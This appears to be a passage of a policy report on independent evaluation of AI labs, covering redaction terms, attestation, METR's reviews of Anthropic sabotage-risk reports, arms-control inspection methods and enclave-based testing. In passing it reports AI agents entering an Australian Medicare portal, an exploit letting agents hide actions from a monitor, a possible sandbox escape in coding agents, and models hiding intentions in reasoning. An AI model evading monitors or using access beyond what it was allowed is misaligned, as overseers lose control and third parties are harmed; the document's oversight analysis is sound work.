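If the developer removes every adverse finding, the figure is 20%, and the reader has learned nothing. There is no evidence that any developer does this. But a reader who doesn't know what proportion of adverse findings was removed can't rule it out, so even an honest company gets less credit for a good result.

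Readers can still learn something when a developer must approve a report before publication. Published criticism is unusually credible, because the developer could have removed it. And if the developer announces a review in advance, readers will notice when no report appears. Anthropic has announced SecureBio's current review, for example, so it could not withhold the report without readers noticing.

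### Redaction from a list

In its second and third tiers, Anthropic gives up the right to approve what evaluators publish but keeps a right to redact. CNA reports that redactions for METR can cover areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. According to UA.News, METR can describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

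A reader of such a report can take the conclusions as METR's own and assume that any missing fact is of a known kind, but only if the list of what may be removed is short. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees.

Even a short list leaves some room for concealment. After a serious accident, companies often have lawyers direct the investigation, and many of the documents it produces may be privileged. Under American law the privilege covers communications with the lawyers, not the underlying facts, so METR could still describe an incident it had reconstructed from logs, but it would be harder to show what executives knew at the time.

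It is harder to explain why Anthropic cut parts of METR's study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. An analysis of what might slow that research down doesn't clearly belong to any of the categories CNA names, so either the full list is longer or different terms applied to that study.

### Redaction of evidence but not of conclusions

Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. The first concerns what training rewarded, and the second covers testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning. Each will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

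Apollo might therefore report that training rewarded subversion in some environments, while OpenAI removed the details of which environments, how often it happened and how large the reward was. Readers would see Apollo's conclusion but would have to trust its judgement. Investors similarly rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices, which they can do because accountants have common standards for what counts as a sound set of books.

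AI safety has no such standards yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is immature. Researchers, she writes, have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Her objection is strongest for findings that need interpretation, since two competent teams could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model was scheming. It is much weaker for a finding that a monitor was off between two dates, which a reader can accept or doubt without knowing much about the method.

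Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will examine at least one such model, but the public will not learn how that model performed. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, the OpenAI Foundation board committee to which Transluce can also appeal. If there were a problem, the committee could press OpenAI to fix it, but outsiders could not tell whether the committee had done so.

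### Company attestation

Apollo can't publish the engineer's remark, or anything else it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees, unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation that what its employee said is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that assessors have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally.

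The rule has some merit for both sides. An engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and attestation lets the company check. The evaluator gets a statement that executives can't later dismiss as one employee's misunderstanding. But she must tell the company what she has heard, and if the list of approved employees is short, the company may easily guess who told her. Formal conversations must also leave a record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

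Readers should treat an attested fact as the company's formal statement, not as something the evaluator has confirmed. A refusal to attest is harder to interpret, because OpenAI might know that the statement is false, be unable to establish whether it is true, or regard it as a trade secret.

A company can also make a false statement in good faith. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One was that training had not penalised the model for revealing misaligned intentions in its chain of thought. Such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions, which would make its written reasoning look more innocent than it was. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have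 been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report as a result. If METR had published the first answer as an attested fact, readers would have had a formal assurance that was probably wrong.

METR also tried to check the answers with people who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact these and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from the company's answers. One interview is weak evidence, but the procedure was sound. OpenAI's rules for Apollo would make that procedure difficult to repeat.

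### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The checklist was part of a review that shows another way to handle redaction. The developer publishes a redacted report, and an outsider who has read the full text tells the public whether the missing passages matter.

Anthropic's report argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR received the full text and the proposed cuts on 20 August 2025. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it judged the redactions by four tests:

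- **Scope.** METR asked what kind of information Anthropic had cut, and how much. The cuts were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research.
- **Justification.** Anthropic cited the danger of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed that the cut information fell under these headings.
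- **Balance.** METR weighed the company's interests against the public's interest in transparency and found the result reasonable.
- **Materiality.** METR considered whether any hidden passage affected its own disagreements with the report.

Two items were material to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than its predecessor, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought withholding the details was appropriate but asked for a summary, which Anthropic added.

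Anthropic marked every cut in the two documents where it occurred, so readers can see where text is missing. They also know that METR, a critical reader, saw nothing in the missing text that undermined the report. METR's criticisms elsewhere make this more believable. It agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant and nine minor issues, after an earlier draft had listed six significant and 17 minor ones. One significant objection was that a model might pursue bad goals by habit, without ever writing its reasoning down.

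The review is weakest on the effective-compute estimate. METR called the estimate material but acknowledged that it couldn't directly verify its accuracy, and the public can't see it. Readers are therefore relying on Anthropic's figures, which METR saw and found only to seem plausible.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR had an informal understanding that the review was only meant to prevent leaks. Formally, Anthropic had something close to a right of prior approval, though it barely used it. Readers know how the review worked only because METR explained it.

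METR (2026) again read the unredacted original for its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and applied four criteria to the redactions. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages that were missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

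### Meta-transparency

Apollo calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". It describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. An evaluator with this right can say what access the developer refused and how redactions limit the conclusions. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

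Knowing about a refusal lets readers correct their estimate of how thorough the inspection was, even though the refusal proves nothing by itself. Otherwise, they may mistake an inspection that would catch 30% of violations for one that would catch 70%.

In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report on its monitoring system and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to independently disclose what it removed. The summary still contained serious findings. One exploit could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and OpenAI's Codex coding agents had a possible way around security restrictions that would have given them their users' full permissions. Readers can be confident that the evaluators found at least these problems, but they can't tell whether the full report contained worse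 ones.

The summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended. Part of that delay was defensible, because a public description of an unpatched vulnerability would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time, and OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo and Transluce provide it.

Meta-transparency can't remove an evaluator's own reluctance to offend. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from the non-public information OpenAI had redacted, nothing important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.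 Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". No contract would list this form of control, and readers learned of it only because the investigators disclosed it.

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI on social media of not giving the access it had promised. According to Infobae, which relays a TechCrunch report, he wrote that OpenAI interpreted the assessment's scope as covering only one part of a model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would keep Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems do what their makers intend. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo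 could ask for more. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

Neither man named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A dated list of requests and answers, like the one Transluce plans to publish, would have been more useful than the exchange on social media. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, which would at least be an honest account of what nobody outside OpenAI knows.

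### What governments learn

Developers can show officials things they would not publish. Officials are used to keeping secrets, and some agencies have classified expertise on weapons that no nonprofit can match. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies agreed to provide major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

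These agreements give officials early access, which a law might not. But neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model or explain an incident. When an institute doesn't publish its results, the public learns only that a test took place.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether the developer of a general-purpose model is complying. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. These powers took effect in August 2026. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a formal answer to the Commission carries more weight than an attestation to a nonprofit. The Act also obliges officials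 to protect trade secrets, so most of what they learn will stay within the Commission. Like Transluce, though, the Commission has to suspect that something exists before it can ask for it.

Illinois will require regular safety audits from 2028, whether or not an official suspects a problem. The audits may never begin if Congress overrides the state law. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects to a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated. He says it would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. A single federal rule would spare companies from answering to many different regulators, but Wiblin says this one would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

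### The Australian Medicare portal

Audits and information requests come too late to help someone whose systems an AI agent has just entered. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and gave notice on 10 September. No outside evaluator or regulator controlled the timing.

From sometime in June until sometime in August, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agents had done. It then knew for at least ten days, and possibly as many as 40, before it gave notice. Unless the Australians had noticed the intrusion themselves, they had no reason during either period to search their logs or close the gap the agents had used.

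A developer may need some of that time. Early reports of an intrusion are often wrong, and OpenAI would have had to trace the agents' actions before it could say much about them. But it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Anthropic's draft bill gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A similar deadline for developers, counted from discovery, would have required notice by 3 September at the latest.

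A deadline of that kind would not have shortened the weeks before the discovery. It might even reward carelessness, because the deadline never takes effect if a developer doesn't search its agents' records. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, and with someone outside the company who can check that the monitoring works. METR may publish assessments of incidents at Anthropic without approval. Apollo's findings at OpenAI are due in public reports, which are a slow way to warn a victim.

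### Sharing between rivals

Rival developers have checked each other directly at least once. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for misaligned behaviour, and each published its results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which included tests for flattery of users, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests.

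Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at prioritising the right instructions but weaker at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The Claude models' results on scheming varied widely with the test, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* adds that Claude refused up to 70% of questions when unsure, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but made up more answers.

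Developers have long since replaced these models, so the arrangement is now more interesting than the scores. Each company published its findings about a competitor, including praise that it had no commercial reason to give. Neither had to reveal much, because the models were already on sale and the main concession was to relax some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Neither company inspected the other's training, internal use or security.

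Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the release of GPT-5. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* reports that Anthropic would still allow access for evaluation and safety work. OpenAI replied that its use followed normal industry practice and that it was disappointed. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had hoped that cross-testing would become a "regular practice".

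In 2026 the two companies turned to shared evaluators instead. METR has staff inside Anthropic and is to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so each company can learn something about the other from METR's published conclusions without opening its own systems to a competitor. In early 2026 METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. It then joined the summer pilot at OpenAI. An organisation that has tested both systems is well placed to notice when one company neglects a precaution the other takes. The rule against working at two laboratories at once would protect trade secrets, but it would prevent that comparison if it covered whole organisations and not just individuals.

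## Letting inspectors confirm a fact without seeing the secret

Redaction and company attestation are both used after an evaluator has seen or heard something sensitive. Arms control experts have worked for decades on an alternative, inspections that reveal as little of the secret as possible, or none of it. They had little choice with nuclear weapons, because a state that lets foreigners examine a warhead reveals its design and may also breach the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids nuclear powers to help others build one.

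### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Its inspectors routinely visit sites that states have declared. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a member state can also request a "challenge" inspection of any facility in another member state, declared or not. Because a factory or military base may hold many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the convention provides for managed access, in which agreed rules let the host hide whatever is irrelevant to the claim being checked.

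The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the rules. Among other things, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices and cover equipment, stores and displays (inspectors call this shrouding)
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists, or what those chemicals break down into
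- ask the inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms instead of entering all of them.

The restriction on samples is the clearest example of the principle. It limits the analysis to what inspectors need to check compliance with the treaty, because a full analysis might reveal what a plant makes and how.

Choosing buildings at random works like a spot check on a developer's records. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and inspectors may enter five, chosen at random. If only one building is used for forbidden work, they have a 25% chance of entering it. If three are, they have a 60% chance of entering at least one. In both cases, the other 15 buildings stay closed.

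In return for these protections, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has hidden is not part of the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the team, which reduces the risk that an inspector is also working for the accuser's intelligence service.

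An evaluator at OpenAI can report a refusal, but a duty like the one in the convention would also require the company to offer her another way to settle the question.

States have made little use of challenge inspections. On 7 April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, Syria, killing about 43 people. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory", more than two decades after the convention took effect. The OPCW has usually dealt with shortcomings more quietly. Its responses have ranged from informal clarifications to technical assistance, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states tend not to use formal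 challenges when a great power backs the suspected violator. The convention's detailed rules are therefore better evidence of what states could agree on than of what works against a determined cheat.

### A device that both sides must trust

Managed access still lets inspectors look at things, whereas an information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows them only a yes or a no. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began building one together in 2007. A detector records the gamma radiation coming from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compares the energies with those of the material the host has declared (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). The unit shows a green light if the material is there and a red light if it is missing or there is too little of it, then deletes the data.

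Such a device must pass two checks, which *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* calls certification and authentication. The host certifies that the device won't leak secrets, and the inspector authenticates it by confirming that it works as designed and that its light reflects a real measurement. Neither side can safely trust the other with the device. Inspectors who supplied it could hide a transmitter in it, and the host, who will probably store it between visits, could rig it to show green.

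Britain and Norway therefore designed it together, using standard commercial parts that either side could examine. Before use, the inspectors can ask the host to swap any module for another, and can then check these modules for alterations. After use, they can examine everything except the module that processed the secret data.

Random selection makes this kind of check much stronger. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. Provided the inspectors can recognise tampering, they have a 90% chance of finding a single rigged unit and a 10% chance of using it. If the host rigs more than one, they are certain to find at least one. The host keeps the unit that measured the warhead, so no device that has handled the secret leaves the site.

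In June 2009 the two countries tested the barrier in a mock dismantlement of a nuclear bomb. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspectors, and used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The hosts took away phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read the inspectors' notes. The inspectors marked their seals with glue containing glitter, which settles in a random pattern that is hard to copy, and later compared photographs of the seals to detect tampering. The barrier showed green all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process.

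The inspectors couldn't confirm, however, that the object was a bomb of the declared type, because the green light showed only that the container held the right material. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialisation problem, and they did not solve it. They also found that shrouding could hide what the inspectors were looking for. The hosts still needed some of the covered tools, so those covers couldn't be sealed and could have concealed a shielded container for stolen material.

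A second exercise in 2010, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, went worse. Britain, now the host, had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests but not volunteer help. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors received no building plans and couldn't find out how the container was made, so they couldn't judge how easily someone might defeat its seals or fool the detector. They left with an incomplete picture of the site. Both exercises were role-play between allies with nothing to hide, but they suggest that the same kind of inspection can succeed or fail depending on how much the host wants to help.

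The first exercise was friendlier, and relations warmed during the week, which helped to build trust but made professional detachment harder to keep. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to catch it cheating, and warn that inspectors can mistake the first for the second. An embedded evaluator who shares an office with a developer's staff for months could make the same mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* also reports that participants in an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 lost confidence easily.

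The developers later tested the barrier on real plutonium, in 2012 at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland and in 2014 on standard samples. In a laboratory, it can now tell whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. Norway and the United Kingdom still describe it as a research tool. Glaser and colleagues point out that tests of this kind have a further weakness, because the host knows exactly which substitutes will pass once the two sides have agreed on a threshold.

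### The zero-knowledge warhead test

An information barrier measures the secret and then has to protect it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test in which nobody measures the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They illustrate it with marbles. Alice has two bags with equal numbers of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs to check and finds that they match, so he can be fairly sure the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. Bob counts both buckets and finds equal totals, so the bags must have held equal numbers. He can't work out how many marbles each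 bag held because he never learned how many were already in the buckets.

In the version for warheads, published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), a beam of neutrons passes through an object and strikes a bank of detectors behind it. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. On their own, the bubble counts would form an X-ray-like picture of the warhead. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with bubbles before the inspection, so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total, N. If a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make g bubbles in a given detector, the host preloads N − g. An inspected object that produces x bubbles then gives an expected total of

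(N − g) + x

which equals N whenever x = g. The simulations behind the paper used N = 5,000, as slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, show. Neutron counts vary at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count, here about 71. The other numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Object and part of it in front of the detector | Preload | Bubbles added | Expected total |
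|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, dense part | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Genuine, thin part | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Substitute, in place of the dense part | 3,500 | 2,000 | 5,500 |

The inspector sees only the total. In the first two cases it is about 5,000, and she can't tell dense parts from thin ones. In the third it is 500 too high, or about seven standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred billion readings.

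The random variation in the readings must not reveal them either. If the preloads were exact, readings behind the dense part would vary less than readings behind the thin part, and repeated tests would reveal the difference. So the host makes the preloads with neutrons too, which makes them vary at random. The variance of the total is then 5,000 in both cases, and the inspector could have generated such numbers without the test.

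A dishonest host could prepare a preload of 3,000 to match the substitute, which would also give 5,000. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which preloaded detectors go with the test object and which go with a reference warhead she accepts as genuine. If her assignment is the opposite of what the host planned, the substitute produces 5,500 and the real warhead 4,500. The host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about 3% over five.

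Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version. They used 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a cover in place of a warhead, with seven detectors and a target of about 1,200 bubbles. The readings varied no more than chance would predict when the arrangement matched the reference. The test immediately detected when cubes were rearranged or a steel cube was added or removed. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. An identical object would have produced differences that large about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests. The experiment showed that the principle works, but it did not use nuclear material or anything as complicated as a warhead.

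Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the original proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They thought the inspector's last-minute choice was one of its most important features, but pointed out that the test shows only that objects are alike. Without a reference warhead known to be genuine, all the containers could be empty and still pass. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) suggests letting the inspector choose some of the items from deployed missiles. At least some of those warheads must be real, so if all the items match, all are real. A state that has already taken its missiles out of service couldn't offer this.

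The test also protects the secret only if it runs correctly. If the object is slightly out of line, the edges of its parts begin to appear in the readings. If the neutron source fails, the inspector sees the bare preload of 3,500 and can infer the missing 1,500. Glaser and Goldston suggested that the two sides photograph the detectors but leave the film undeveloped while the host checks the readings in private. The host could then withhold a reading that leaked secret information, but an altered reading would not match the photograph.

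### Who carries out the inspections

Someone has to choose the detectors, the rooms and the samples. Researchers using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University looked at who does this in arms control treaties. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, count 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015:

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
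|---|---|---|
| The states themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body the treaty created, or another outside institution | 5% | 47% |

Two states can inspect each other without much organisation. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched the trucks leave, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. When many states are involved, a common institution saves each from inspecting all the others, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, though they account for only 21% of all mechanisms.

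The figures describe what treaties provide for, not how often anyone carried out an inspection or whether it caught cheating. Several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so the total of 99 overstates the number of independent cases. The data also leave out failed negotiations, some of which may have failed because the parties could not agree on inspectors. The analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues give the number of treaties as 33, not 31. The gap between 5% and 47% is too large for such problems to explain, but smaller differences in the data should be treated with caution.

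In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the treaties' verification from 0 to 100. American agreements with Moscow scored highest, with 58.69 for START I, while the Biological Weapons Convention got 18.82. The researchers chose the scoring weights themselves, so the exact ranking means little. They attribute the high scores mainly to political symmetry, since both sides could demand the same access, rather than to the danger of the weapons. This is discouraging for embedded evaluation, because the evaluator has no equally valuable secrets to offer in return. Two rival developers, or the United States and China, would be in a more symmetrical position.

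An international inspectorate for AI would also struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency at $80,000 to $130,000, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. The inspected companies would want to hire the same people an AI treaty needs as inspectors, which would create a conflict of interest as well as a shortage.

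### What works in an AI laboratory

Much of warhead inspection depends on each warhead being in only one place. Inspectors can seal its container and know where it is. A developer can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, without changing the original, so sealing one server doesn't rule out copies elsewhere.

Watching the exits has a similar weakness. During a challenge inspection, inspectors may search goods vehicles but not people or their personal cars, and they may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they enter the site. While they wait, they can sample soil and waste water around the site, where chemical traces may remain. An AI company, however, can delete a log in seconds and send a model abroad over a cable, so managed access in an AI laboratory requires records that the company can't quietly alter before the inspectors arrive.

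A laboratory's work also changes too fast for the preparation that Norway and the United Kingdom recommend, which involves several visits and detailed procedures agreed in advance. Rules that name kinds of information, such as customer data, will last longer than a list of particular systems. Stationing inspectors permanently on site, as at Votkinsk, also helps because they learn about changes as they happen.

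Inspectors can use comparison with a reference to check one important claim, that the model customers use is the one an evaluator tested. The tested model is the reference, so there is no initialisation problem. A short digital fingerprint, computed from the weights, can show that two copies are identical without revealing them. Unlike a neutron test, this check gives an exact answer, and it can be repeated with almost no effort. But even the smallest update changes the fingerprint completely, so inspectors can't use it to tell a harmless correction from a dangerous change. Comparison also doesn't work for a claim such as "training did not reward deception", because nobody has a training run known to be safe that could serve as the reference.

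Information barriers suit claims about quantities. Checking whether a training run used more than an agreed amount of computing is much like checking whether a plutonium ratio exceeds a threshold, and secure hardware could act as the barrier. Information barriers don't suit claims about whether a model is dangerous, because someone has to judge that, and a green light would only hide who made the judgement.

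Even yes-or-no answers reveal secrets if an inspector can ask enough questions. An inspector who can choose a new threshold for each question can halve the range of possible values every time, so 20 answers are enough to single out one value among about a million. Both sides should therefore fix the thresholds in advance and limit the number of questions. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the inspected party should be able to check what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it unproven that monitors of AI computing could meet this standard against a state. He also argues that the trade-off between detection and exposure can worsen by itself, because a state that fears what others could infer from its data restricts that data, and the other side becomes less certain and demands more access. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year under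 a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspectors could have helped to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but they might also have spied. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not cover underground tests.

Random selection and the duty to offer other evidence transfer best to AI, because neither requires an object that stays in one place or a reference to compare against. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor covered every internal session in October. It could give the evaluators a numbered list of sessions with the contents hidden, and they could pick 500 at random and ask for the monitor's record of each. If a record contained customer data, the developer could show only the time and the monitor's verdict, or let one evaluator read the record on a screen. The test would take little enough effort to repeat every week, and the developer could keep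 its architecture and training methods private. The main weakness is that the list could omit sessions, which the evaluators could discover only by comparing it with a separate record of what the machines had been doing.

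## Proof from secure hardware and cryptography

A fingerprint can show that two copies of a model are identical, but evaluators also have to test the model, and the two sides have to agree on whose computers to use. The developer can read the questions if the test runs on its own machines, but has to hand over the weights if the test runs on the evaluator's.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this as a problem of mutual privacy. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep secret, and R_M is what the owner needs from her. The problem exists when

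P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. Developers want to hide a model's weights, and evaluators want to hide their test questions. Developers may also want to hide the model's architecture, training data and safeguards, and evaluators may want to hide how they score the answers. Even the version number can be sensitive. An evaluator needs to know exactly which version she tested, but a developer may prefer to be vague, because a cautious version does better in a safety test but may sell less well. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

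Evaluators keep their test questions secret because a model that has trained on them will score too well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had trained on test questions. Developers usually promise by contract not to record the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise, and a developer can break it by accident. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights simply to keep a test secret.

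### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. It encrypts its memory with a key that the chip creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops, so someone who removed and examined the memory would find only encrypted data.

The evaluator and the developer could therefore both send their secrets to an enclave, provided they knew what software it was running. Remote attestation tells them. In a company attestation, executives vouch for a fact, whereas here a chip signs a message about its own software. A test would go as follows:

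1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the next layer before handing over control. The hashes cover everything from the firmware to the program that will run the test.
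3. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the new public key and the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is hers and compares the hashes with those of the software she has approved. The evaluator and the developer each do this for themselves.
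5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Each sends the enclave a decryption key that only the enclave can unlock.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and questions and runs the test.
7. The chip signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test. The enclave then shuts down and its memory is lost.

The random number prevents a dishonest host from replaying a report made before it changed the software. Including the public key in the report prevents the host from passing on a genuine report from one machine while collecting the secrets on another.

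A hash is only useful to a verifier who knows which software produced it. Ideally, the software is open source and anyone who rebuilds it gets an identical copy, with the same hash. One honest person can then expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash. The lowest layers of firmware are an exception because they are secret, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. However, every customer gets the same version, and the machine's operator can't prepare a special one for a particular victim.

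Step 4 becomes harder when the parties also want to hide their code. A developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, but the evaluator can't safely approve a program that might copy her questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code if a software tool confirms that those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere. The evaluator might learn that the hidden code multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, but not in what order.

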